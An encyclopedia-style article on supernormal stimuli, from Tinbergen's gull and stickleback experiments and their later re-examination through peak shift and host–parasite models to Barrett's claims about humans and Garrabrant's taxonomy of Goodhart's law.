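# Supernormal stimuli: evolved preferences in engineered environments

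## What Tinbergen and his successors found in animals

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for. The term comes from Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist who worked in ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In his best-known example, a newly hatched gull chick pecks more at a red stick with white bands than at a model of its parent's head. Later researchers found gulls that prefer oversized dummy eggs, female fish that prefer oversized dummy males, and male beetles that try to mate with beer bottles.

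Writers on human behaviour have used the idea to explain overeating, gambling, heavy use of social media and, more recently, the appeal of AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Their arguments depend on evolved proxies, which are cues or preferences that selection favoured because they went with survival or reproduction in past environments. The standard example is a taste for sweetness. Ripe fruit is sweet and supplies energy, so animals with this taste tended to eat well, although the taste responds only to what touches the tongue. Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it.

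The ancestral environment of a preference is the range of conditions in which selection favoured it. This range differs from trait to trait, since a liking for sugar is far older than the human species and some social preferences are probably much younger. Biologists know these ranges only in part. Evolutionary mismatch is harm or malfunction that arises because the environment changed faster than an evolved trait could.

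Mismatch can occur without a supernormal stimulus. A hedgehog that curls up in front of a car dies because of a mismatch, though nothing about the car attracts it. A supernormal stimulus can also be harmless. A chick that pecks at a painted stick for half a minute loses very little.

### Sign stimuli

The gull experiments grew out of a theory about how animals recognise things. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an innate response always depends on only a few features of the animal's situation, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores the rest even when its senses can detect them. Many birds flee from a cardboard shape moving overhead if it has a short neck, as a hawk does, whatever its wings and tail look like. A pike will hunt a shiny silver object pulled through the water. Tinbergen supposed that each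 such response had its own mechanism in the nervous system, the "innate releasing mechanism". Ethologists now seldom use that concept, but the observation that a few simple features can set off complicated behaviour has lasted better.

Tinbergen's own evidence came mostly from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red on the throat and belly in spring and defend a territory. He placed models in more than twenty occupied territories. The models were dead sticklebacks or crude shapes, either red underneath or silver like a male outside the breeding season. The territory owners attacked the red-bellied models much more intensely, and the accuracy of the shape made little difference. A male that had grown up without ever seeing another stickleback reacted the same way. Similarly, the ornithologist David Lack found that English robins attacked a tuft of red breast feathers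 but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

The red dummy and the tuft of feathers worked despite being poor copies, but nobody showed that they worked better than a live rival, so strictly neither result is a case of supernormality. Both results do show how supernormality could arise. In a stream, a male can safely rely on red to identify a rival, because almost anything red that enters his territory is another male. An experimenter, however, can enlarge or rearrange the few features that matter and leave out everything else.

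### The colour of the patch

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the end of the lower half. The chick pecks at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food in response. In 1937, Friedrich Goethe tested the patch with two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural bill and one with the patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other, and two chicks from an incubator also favoured the red patch. Tinbergen thought the test convincing but too narrow, because it did not show whether other colours would work as well or whether the position of the patch mattered.

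Tinbergen tried to fill the gap with cardboard heads that had yellow bills and patches varying in colour and position. He and his students counted the pecks at each head. Textbooks usually report a clear-cut result. A caption in Macmillan's *Releasing a Fixed Action Pattern*, for example, credits Tinbergen with showing that the red dot is the critical component that releases pecking.

The original data were messier. According to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, Tinbergen left field notes, data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and they eventually came to ten Cate. Ten Cate compared the figures with the accounts Tinbergen published over the years and described the discrepancies in a 2009 essay. In the first experiment, the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed his method, concluding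 that the chicks had lost interest in the red-patched model because he had shown it much more often than any other.

That explanation was reasonable, but he never repeated the full experiment with every model shown equally often. According to a news report in *Nature*, reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he instead compared only red and black, showing each equally often, and found that the chicks preferred red. He used this result to calculate a correction factor for the earlier figures, which lowered the scores of the other colours. He was open about the correction in 1949, but his books *The Study of Instinct* (1951) and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953) leave it out, and a reader of either would suppose that the chicks had simply chosen red. The *Nature* report, which *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes, compares the study to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary each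 time its author retold the story".

Some of ten Cate's students then proposed repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested chicks with replicas of the old models, using two procedures. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had in fact done, red was not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell off disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, as Tinbergen later claimed to have done but never did, red came first and the order of the other models stayed the same. Tinbergen had been right that chicks prefer red, and right that showing it too often had distorted his original result.

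The disputed figures concern only the colour of a patch on an otherwise ordinary bill, so they are not a reason to doubt supernormal stimuli in general, though they are sometimes cited as one. The red rod result comes from a separate set of tests with its own strengths and weaknesses. In both sets of tests, however, the number of pecks depends on what else a chick has seen and how often.

### The red rod

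Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck published the rod experiments in 1950. They showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted pecks. A model with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than the standard one. The most effective object they found was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. It hardly resembled a gull, yet it drew more pecks than a lifelike three-dimensional model of the parent's head.

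They did not test the difference statistically, as Ross-Smith (2009) points out in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Ross-Smith repeated the comparison with a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. She hatched the chicks in an incubator so that they had never seen a parent, then showed each one a rod, a flat card model of an adult head and other objects in random order. In a test of 31 chicks, about a day old on average, the rod drew 21.7 pecks per half-minute and the card head 17.1. In a second test of 22 chicks, the figures were 20.9 and 10.4.

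The second test also separated the rod's features. Ross-Smith added them to the card head one at a time:

| Model | Mean pecks per 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary card head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a mainly red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

Length and thinness made almost no difference. Most of the gain came from the white stripes, which no large gull has on its bill. The gains from the separate features add up to about 10.9 pecks, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5, so the chicks seem to respond to each feature more or less independently and sum the effects.

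In a third test, with another 22 chicks, the rod drew 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the other models in that session combined several of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suggests that such models bring chicks close to their maximum pecking rate. This may explain the combined models' high scores, but not why a plain head of the same design scored twice as high as it had a few days before. Across three tests by the same researcher, the rod's advantage over the ordinary head ranged from almost none to twice as many pecks.

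Results from other species are also mixed. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman found that the chicks pecked no more at a long, thin bill than at a standard one, which agrees with Ross-Smith's finding on shape and conflicts with the 1950 report. But Ross-Smith cites supernormal pecking in several gull species whose adults have no red patch.

It is also somewhat unclear what the chick takes the rod to be. In 1981 Michael Conover and Don Miller noticed that ring-billed gull chicks peeped at model heads, as they do near a parent, but stayed fairly quiet with rods, even while pecking them hard. They inferred that the chicks took the rods for food. Ross-Smith leans towards the same view because parents on Flat Holm feed their young many ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. If this is correct, the rod should be compared with a worm, and comparing it with a head cannot show how exaggerated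 it is. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. Peak shift, a learning effect in which an animal responds most strongly to a stimulus more extreme than the rewarded one, might also explain supernormal responses in general.

So the basic effect is probably real, but smaller and less consistent than its fame suggests. All of these comparisons also tested the rod against a model rather than a living parent that moves, calls and produces food.

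### Eggs, dummy males and beer bottles

Gulls will try to incubate many rounded objects besides eggs. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, and Rudi Drent studied this behaviour in one of the longest projects in ethology. According to Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, their group at Groningen worked on herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 and tested the birds with pairs of dummy eggs. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that Baerends painted about two hundred dummies in different patterns, and also made glass, square and giant ones, for use in a colony on the island of Terschelling.

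Researchers usually measured preference by giving the bird a choice. They put two dummy eggs on the rim of a gull's nest and recorded which one the returning bird rolled in first. Gulls tended to take the larger, even when it was bigger than any egg a gull lays. This design is better than counting pecks at one model after another, because the bird sees both objects at once and neither has the advantage of novelty. Ross-Smith also lists supernormal responses to egg size or colour in oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

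In experiments published in 1989, William Rowland used the same kind of choice to study mating in sticklebacks. He offered females that were ready to spawn two dummy males at once, moved the dummies to imitate courtship, and recorded which one the female responded to. The females favoured the larger dummy, even when it was larger than males of the species normally grow. A male's size may well have been a useful cue to his quality.

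In a short 1983 field report, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described males of *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, a large brown Australian jewel beetle, trying to mate with discarded stubbies, a squat kind of beer bottle. The glass was close in colour to the female's wing covers and had small raised bumps that caught the light much as her pitted surface does. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted males. Males that mounted a bottle stayed until the observers pulled them off. One male persisted while ants bit his exposed genitals, and a dead male covered in ants lay nearby.

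### What a claim of harm has to show

To show that a supernormal object harms an animal, researchers need evidence that the animal responds to it more strongly than to the natural one, that it neglects the natural one as a result, and that this damages whatever the response was for, such as feeding, hatching eggs or producing young. A strong response is not enough, because an animal may respond eagerly to an artificial object and still attend to the real one. Neglect can also be harmless. A lamb that prefers a bottle to its mother neglects her but grows well, because the bottle contains milk.

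The experiments with gull chicks show only a stronger response. Nobody gave chicks a choice between a rod and a parent with food, or checked whether they ate less after seeing the rod. Ross-Smith suggests that gulls may not have evolved striped bills because fast pecking uses energy and a bill that was too attractive might keep a chick from turning to the food in front of it. She did not measure either effect.

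The egg tests show slightly more, because a gull that rolls in the giant dummy first has passed over the smaller one, at least for a moment. But she may fetch the smaller one next, and a record of first choices doesn't show how many eggs failed to hatch. Rowland's females chose between two dummies, so his tests cannot show whether a female would turn down a live male, or whether she would spawn less often if she did.

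Only the beetle case has evidence bearing on all the requirements. The males stayed on the bottles when they could have been searching for females, they could not reproduce there, and at least one stayed while under attack. But Gwynne and Rentz did not put a female beside a bottle, so the claim that the bottle was more attractive than a female is inferred from the males' persistence. Gwynne and Rentz also warned that litter could interfere with the species' mating, but they had no figures on whether it did.

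Cuckoo chicks may be a natural example of a supernormal stimulus, but their appeal to foster parents doesn't explain the death of the host's brood. Ross-Smith cites research in which the cuckoo chick's wide, colourful gape and intense begging stimulate its foster parents more than their own young do, though she notes that other work disagrees. The foster parents lose a season raising a stranger. Their own brood dies because a young common cuckoo pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest soon after it hatches, which would happen even if the parents found it no more appealing than their own chicks.

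## Why a response can be strongest outside the natural range

When a gull rolls a dummy egg larger than any gull can lay into its nest, it is responding to something that neither it nor its ancestors had encountered. Lorenz and Tinbergen explained such responses by proposing a special mechanism for each instinct. Later researchers mostly started from the more general fact that every animal meets objects slightly different from those it knows, and that neither learning nor natural selection can determine all of its responses in advance.

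### The innate releasing mechanism

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who developed the theory with Tinbergen, compared a sign stimulus to a key and the innate releasing mechanism to a lock. He supposed that the urge to perform an instinctive act builds up inside the animal, and that the mechanism holds that urge back until the animal sees the right stimulus, such as a rival stickleback's red belly.

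Comparing a stimulus to a key in a lock explains why a crude dummy can work, since a key needs only a few correct notches, but not why a wrong key should work better than the right one. Ethologists added a rule that the effects of separate features sum, which fits the roughly additive scores of the gull models. But the rule doesn't explain why white stripes on a bill should strengthen the response at all.

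Ethologists also came to doubt the division between innate and learned recognition on which the theory depended. Hailman found that laughing gull chicks became choosier about model heads as they gained experience in the nest, so some of what had looked like a fully formed instinct was learned. Meanwhile, psychologists training animals in laboratories found the same kinds of bias that ethologists had found in the field. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), the ethologists Ghirlanda and Enquist see little justification for attributing innate and learned responses to different mechanisms. They treat evolution and individual learning as two ways of acquiring the same sort of association.

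### Peak shift

A generalization gradient shows how strongly an animal responds to stimuli according to how closely they resemble a familiar one. *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, which compares two theories about these gradients, describes one that Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured in 1956. They rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, and then showed them eleven wavelengths between 490 and 610 in random order. The pigeons pecked most at 550 and less on either side, so the gradient was roughly bell-shaped.

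In 1959 H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a 550-nanometre light for food. A control group was trained only with that light, while the other groups also saw an unrewarded light of 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres. The control group responded most at 550, but the others responded most to a shorter wavelength that had never earned them food. This displacement away from the unrewarded stimulus is called peak shift, and it was larger the closer the unrewarded light was to 550.

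The American psychologist Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, two decades before Hanson's experiment. In his account, reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Non-reward creates an inhibition that spreads in the same way from the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the animal's response is the difference between the two.

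An invented example shows how this moves the peak. Suppose an animal earns a reward at 10 on some scale and nothing at 8, and that the inhibition is 0.6 times as strong as the excitation. The net response to a stimulus *x* is

r(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.6 · exp(−(x − 8)²/8)

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
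| 10 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The excitation curve peaks at 10, so it is almost flat there, while the inhibition curve is falling steeply. Moving from 10 to 10.7 therefore lowers excitation by about 0.06 and inhibition by about 0.12. Beyond 10.7, excitation falls faster than inhibition. If the unrewarded stimulus is at 6 instead of 8, inhibition is weaker at 10 and the peak response moves back to about 10.3, which agrees with Hanson's finding that distant pairs produce smaller shifts.

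In this example, the peak response is only about 10 per cent higher than the response at 10, and by 12 the animal responds less than it does to the rewarded stimulus. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference. An animal with a shifted peak prefers a stimulus somewhat more extreme than the one it knows, but not an indefinitely extreme one.

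Spence's subtraction is only an approximation. It implies that discrimination training should lower the response everywhere, yet Hanson's pigeons pecked faster at their new peak than the control birds did at 550 nm. Kalish and Guttman also found that adding separate gradients gives wrong predictions when an animal has learned two or three rewarded stimuli.

Adaptation-level theory instead holds that the animal learns a relation rather than a particular value. For example, it learns to respond to stimuli slightly above the average of those it has met, so if the average changes during testing, the preferred stimulus changes too. David Thomas and colleagues found support for this in 1991, when they trained people to respond to the second of eleven light intensities but not the fourth. When they tested all eleven, the peak response moved towards the fourth, which Spence's theory does not allow.

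*A step to the left and a jump to the right* reports a similar test with 24 students, who judged how long a square stayed on a screen. When the tenth of eleven durations was correct and the eighth was wrong, their responses averaged 9.09 on the scale. Spence's theory predicted a peak above 10, and adaptation-level theory predicted one near 8. Only one test duration was longer than the tenth, which alone would pull the average down, so the result is weaker evidence against Spence. In another experiment, people told to treat tilted lines as the hands of a clock showed no peak shift. The effect seems to occur only when subjects treat the stimuli as points on a continuous scale rather than as members of familiar categories.

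Even so, researchers have found peak shift in goldfish, chickens, pigeons, rats, guinea pigs, horses, monkeys and humans. Whichever theory is right, which stimulus gets the strongest response depends on what other stimuli the animal has encountered. This may partly explain why the gull chicks' pecking varied so much with the set of models they were shown.

### Why more is different from merely different

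Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed research in ethology and psychology and concluded that the shape of the response gradient depends on whether a change rearranges stimulation, as a change of colour does, or adds to it, as a brighter light does. When the amount of stimulation stays constant, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus. When the stimulus becomes more intense, the response often keeps rising, and some novel stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one.

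In a noise experiment published in 1975, one group of rats learned to respond at 78 decibels but not at 87, and another group learned the reverse. Both groups responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, and more still beyond it. Gulls offered two grey dummy eggs consistently chose the lighter one, though they did not reliably prefer a white dummy. Male grayling butterflies chased darker dummy females more than lighter ones.

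Size seems to behave partly like intensity, perhaps because a larger object stimulates more of the sense organ. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* reports that rats trained to approach a panel of one length approached longer panels more readily than shorter ones, and responded more strongly to a panel twice the trained length than to the trained panel itself. This makes the gulls' preference for giant eggs less puzzling, since rats also showed a bias towards larger objects in a task that didn't involve eggs.

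Responses to increasing intensity eventually peak. In one experiment, twelve pigeons learned to distinguish two intensities of light. Six then saw only three intensities beyond the rewarded one, and two of them responded most to the most extreme. The other six saw a wider range, and all of them responded most to an intensity short of its extremes. A curve may therefore seem to rise indefinitely only because the experiment did not include stimuli extreme enough to show the peak.

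The direction of the change can matter too. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* (2023), people learned that one intensity of a cue predicted an unpleasant event. When the weakest cue was the safe one, they expected the event most at the strongest intensity, above the one that had predicted it. When the strongest cue was safe, their expectation still peaked at the intensity that had predicted the event, whereas the rats' gradients had reversed with their training.

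Ghirlanda and Enquist's review also found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses. The same patterns appear in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and in both learned and inherited responses. A preference for an exaggerated object is therefore not by itself evidence of an evolved preference for the natural one. Hanson's pigeons, for example, acquired their preference in a few training sessions with a lit key.

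### Overlap and neural networks

Ordinary ideas of similarity cannot explain why a novel stimulus can draw the strongest response, because nothing can resemble a familiar stimulus more than that stimulus resembles itself. *Intensity generalisation* (Ghirlanda, 2002) argues that theories based on similarity therefore have trouble explaining intensity data, and that a better theory has to start with how the sense organs react.

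Ghirlanda and Enquist's 1999 model represents each stimulus as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell. The overlap between two stimuli is the sum of the products of their activities, cell by cell:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose a sense organ has two cells, which a familiar stimulus activates at 0.5 and 0.3. The overlap between two stimuli is found by multiplying their activations for each cell and adding the results, so the familiar stimulus has an overlap with itself of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. A stronger stimulus that activates the cells at 0.8 and 0.3 has an overlap with the familiar one of 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49. A weaker stimulus, at 0.2 and 0.3, is just as far from the familiar one, but its overlap is only 0.19. A rule based on distance would rate the stronger and weaker stimuli equally, while a rule based on overlap would rate the stronger one highest, above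 even the familiar one.

To predict how an animal will rank a new stimulus *s*, the model takes its overlap with the rewarded stimulus and subtracts its overlap with the unrewarded one:

d(s) = s · s⁺ − s · s⁻

If all the stimuli have the same total intensity, none can overlap more with the rewarded stimulus than that stimulus overlaps with itself. A peak shift then requires an unrewarded stimulus close enough to the rewarded one to affect the response, as in Hanson's experiment. If intensity varies, the index can keep rising until the receptors reach their limit. The model thus produces both shapes in the 2003 review without assuming them.

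Ghirlanda and Enquist apply the same reasoning to ringed plovers, small wading birds whose eggs have dark brown speckles on a light brown background. In a 1937 study, plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white. If the egg is the positive stimulus and the surrounding sand or gravel is the negative one, the dummy exaggerates the features that distinguish an egg from its surroundings. The study included too few other dummies to confirm this. Similarly, male zebra finches learn to recognise females from their parents' appearance, and they prefer a beak colour shifted from their mother's, away from their father's.

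Ghirlanda and Enquist also built artificial neural networks, which are simplified computer models of nerve cells, and obtained the same results. In the simplest kind of network, each receptor connects to an output cell with an adjustable weight, and the output is the sum of each receptor's activity times its weight. Training raises the weights of receptors that are active when a response is right and lowers the weights of those active when it is wrong. After training, the weights roughly resemble the rewarded pattern minus the unrewarded one, so the output for a new stimulus behaves much like d(s). Training fixes the output only for the patterns in the training set. Another pattern can activate the positively weighted receptors more, or the negatively weighted ones less, and the network will then respond to it more strongly than to anything in its training. Researchers have since used this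 property to compute images that excite chosen neurons in animals.

An animal could avoid such errors only if it stored a separate correct response to every possible stimulus. In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (2002), Enquist, Arak and colleagues calculate that a sense organ with only 1,000 on-or-off receptors could receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, far more than any brain or genome could store. Animals therefore have to generalize, and any practical rule for doing so will give the wrong response to some stimuli.

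The overlap rule cannot by itself explain how animals generalize between tilted lines, which all cross the same small patch of the eye, or why learning about one cue can block learning about another. It predicts how an animal will rank stimuli, but it needs further assumptions to predict how strongly the animal will respond to each. Ghirlanda and Enquist expect that a fuller model would have to include the processing between the sense organs and the response.

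### Selection on one side only

When an animal learns a response, a trainer or its own mistakes expose it to unrewarded stimuli. For an inherited response, natural selection has to provide the equivalent correction. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that selection often does this on only one side of the natural range. Selection can correct a response to a stimulus only if animals encounter that stimulus and responding wrongly reduces their survival or reproduction, so the response goes uncorrected on a side where no such stimuli occur.

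A gull, for example, may often have a pebble or an undersized egg near its nest. A gull that preferred these to full-sized eggs would leave fewer young, so selection favours birds whose interest in an egg increases with its size. Eggs twice the normal size do not occur in gull nests, so a gull that would prefer one leaves no fewer young, and selection does not weaken the response to sizes above the natural range.

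The argument explains why supernormal responses tend to have a direction, which random error would not explain. It can also be tested in principle. If a species has long lived alongside large, worthless egg-like objects, its preference for size should level off or reverse. In practice, biologists rarely know enough about a species' past to say in advance on which side responding was harmful, and once they know the preference, they can easily come up with a history that fits it. The argument also cannot be used to predict how strong the uncorrected response will be, which depends on how the animal generalizes.

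Enquist and colleagues also argue that responses can change by chance. If a signal is not in use, mutations that change an animal's response to it have no effect on survival, so the response can drift. At any moment, the animal would probably respond far too strongly to some unused signals, but this does no harm until something in the environment begins to produce them.

### When the stimulus evolves too

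Unlike a painted stick, a parasite benefits from a stronger response and evolves in ways that obtain it. Enquist and colleagues simulated this kind of conflict between two populations of 100, which they called actors and reactors. When an actor is present, a reactor chooses an effort *x* between 0 and 1. The actor receives *x* and the reactor receives *x* − *x*², so the reactor does best at an effort of 0.5, where it receives 0.25. It would receive 0.21 at an effort of 0.7 and nothing at 1. Mutations can change an actor's appearance or a reactor's response to one appearance.

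With only one possible appearance, the reactors' effort stayed at its best value over 15,000 generations. With two or more, no outcome was stable. In most runs the actors found appearances that drew more effort than was best for the reactors, the reactors became less sensitive to these appearances, and new ones replaced them. The reactors put in more effort when more appearances were available. Because the simulation gave the reactors a separate response to each appearance, with no generalization between them, it shows that exploitation can arise from drift alone, but not how much exaggeration a real animal would tolerate.

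Brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, are the best-studied natural case. A single cuckoo chick's calls can make reed warblers bring as much food as they would to a whole brood of their own. But the calls are not supernormal for every species, and can even reduce feeding. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played cuckoo calls beside the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use, and expected the parents to bring more food. Males brought less than when they heard swallow chicks or nothing, and females brought less when the recorded cuckoos had grown up in warbler nests. The cuckoo recordings were somewhat quieter than the swallow recordings, which may explain part of the difference between the two, but not why feeding fell below its level in silence.

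A parasite can also exaggerate only so far. In the 2001 paper *Parasites and supernormal manipulation*, Øistein Holen and colleagues modelled this limit and found that hosts keep accepting a parasite's signal only while its intensity is below a threshold, which depends on how common parasites are. If parasites are rare, a chick that begs very hard is almost certainly the host's own, and a parent that rejected hard beggars would mostly starve its own young. As parasites become more common, extreme begging becomes a better sign of a parasite. Above the threshold, hosts that reject the most intense signals leave more offspring than hosts that accept everything, so rejection spreads.

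When exploiter and exploited evolve together, the threshold should keep exaggeration moderate or parasites rare, and should often make close imitation a better strategy than exaggeration. Other models give similar results. Lehtonen (2014), in *Sexual deception*, found that accurate mimicry can persist under many conditions when victims do not discriminate. Where deception harms the victim enough, it can favour more discriminating victims and, in turn, finer mimicry. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, found that when hosts can learn what their own eggs look like, parasites evolve better copies and hosts come to tolerate only smaller differences. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* describes how some hosts make copying harder by laying eggs with individual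 markings that work like signatures.

This balance depends on the two sides changing at comparable speeds. Holen's threshold protects hosts only after rejecters have appeared and spread, which takes many generations. An exploiter that can try many signals within one host generation may find an effective one and replace it before selection can act on the hosts. Enquist and colleagues suggest that humans are especially vulnerable to this because cultural innovations appear much faster than genetic ones. Their simulated actors gained the advantage even without this difference in speed.

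Animals can learn defences within a single lifetime, much faster than inherited defences evolve. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (2025) reports that hosts adjust which eggs they throw out after a cuckoo has laid in their nest. Even when an exploiter changes too fast for natural selection to keep up, its victims can still learn to resist it if its signal differs noticeably from the real thing and they can connect the signal with the harm.

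## The case that evolved preferences are proxies that fail at extremes

People make most of the exaggerated objects that attract them, whereas a reed warbler does not choose to have a cuckoo in its nest. This difference is central to the work of Deirdre Barrett, a Harvard Medical School psychologist who applied Tinbergen's idea of supernormal stimuli to human life in two books. Goodhart's law makes her argument more exact by describing how a cue that tracks a benefit can stop tracking it.

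### Barrett's extension to humans

Barrett's *Waistland* (2007) argues that salt, sugar and fat were scarce where human bodies evolved, so a strong liking for them was useful. Food manufacturers and advertisers, the book says, now exaggerate the qualities that appealed to hunter-gatherers. In the Harvard Gazette's *Getting to obesity's bottom line* (2007), Barrett warns people against trusting their instincts about food and proposes warning labels and taxes for junk food, like those for cigarettes.

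In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett (2010) extends the argument to sex, child care, television and war. Her examples include sugary drinks, pornography, huge-eyed stuffed animals and speeches about menacing enemies. She writes that people have "reversed the relationship between instinct and object". Instincts once led people towards scarce things they needed, such as energy-rich food, but people now make objects to satisfy those instincts, whether or not the objects meet the need.

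This is a stronger claim than evolutionary mismatch alone. Cars harm hedgehogs by accident, since hedgehogs' preferences played no part in the spread of cars, whereas sweets spread because people like them. If Barrett is right, people will tend to change their surroundings to suit their preferences, and will continue after the changes stop helping them.

Her case is most convincing for food, where both the cue and the need are familiar. She sometimes stretches the term elsewhere, as when she counts atomic bombs among the dangerous products of human instinct. A bomb doesn't exaggerate anything that people evolved to seek. At most, propaganda exaggerates an enemy and people build bombs in response. She also describes human instincts as products of life on the savannah 10,000 years ago. By then people lived on every continent except Antarctica, and the taste for sugar had evolved long before.

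Barrett thinks people, unlike Tinbergen's birds, can recognise a supernormal stimulus and override the instinct. She also reports that cravings for processed food fade within days after a person switches to whole foods. If so, habit probably accounts for part of the attraction, since a purely inherited preference should not fade so quickly.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

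John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, illustrate the law with a campaign against plague in Hanoi. In 1902 the French colonial government paid residents for dead rats and later, when the corpses became a nuisance, for tails alone. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed, and some residents were farming rats. When the payments stopped, people released the now worthless rats and the population surged.

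In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. He illustrates them with height and basketball skill, which are correlated.

| Type | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high proxy value partly reflects the difference between the proxy and the goal | A random person seven feet tall is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6 ft 3 in |
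| Causal | The proxy does not cause the goal, so raising one need not raise the other | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Extremal | Very high values occur in conditions unlike those in which people observed the correlation | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Adversarial | Others with different aims find ways to score well on the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

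Regressional failure occurs whenever a proxy is imperfect, but it is mild. Someone who knows only the candidates' heights should still choose the tallest, even though he will probably play less well than his height suggests. Causal failure does not occur when people only choose among existing cases. A forager who picks the sweetest wild fruit gets energy from it, but a cook who adds an artificial sweetener increases sweetness without adding energy.

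In a later paper, David Manheim and Garrabrant give the four types a mathematical form. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), they define the extremal type by a change in the relationship between proxy and goal at extreme values. They subdivide the causal type by how the proxy and goal are related, and the adversarial type by how the regulator and agent behave.

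Garrabrant's main human example of extremal Goodhart is sugar, which was scarce when people evolved a taste for it. People later became good at obtaining it, ate far too much and became less healthy.

### How a good correlation can fail

Garrabrant also gives an abstract example in which a proxy fails although nobody tampers with it. Suppose that the proxy and the goal each follow a bell-shaped distribution around an average of 0, with the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, as the unit. If their correlation is 0.8, the goal rises on average by 0.8 for each unit that the proxy rises. Suppose also that some combinations are impossible, so that every point must lie within a certain distance of the centre. With a radius of 3, a proxy value *u* and a goal value *v* must satisfy

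u² + v² ≤ 9

The goal can therefore be no higher than √(9 − u²).

| Proxy | Goal predicted by the trend | Highest possible goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 2.24 |
| 2.34 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| 2.6 | 2.08 | 1.50 |
| 2.9 | 2.32 | 0.77 |
| 3.0 | 2.40 | 0 |

Up to a proxy value of about 2.34, the boundary allows the goal value that the trend predicts. When the proxy is 2.9, the trend predicts a goal value of about 2.3, but the goal cannot exceed 0.77. When the proxy is 3, the goal can only be 0, which is average.

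Someone who observed natural cases would be unlikely to notice the problem. The boundary excludes only about 3 per cent of the original distribution. About one in 500 of the remaining points has a proxy above 2.34, and roughly one in a million has a proxy above 2.9. The point with the highest proxy out of a hundred will usually have a good value of the goal too, but the one with the highest proxy out of a hundred million will have a proxy close to 3 and a goal not much above 0. The correlation is the same in both cases, but in the larger search the boundary determines which point has the highest proxy.

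Without the boundary, a higher proxy value would always predict a higher goal value, and only regressional failure would remain. A strong correlation under ordinary conditions can occur with or without the boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation (estimating values between known cases) and extrapolation (estimating values beyond them). Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the relationship between proxy and goal can change sharply with little warning.

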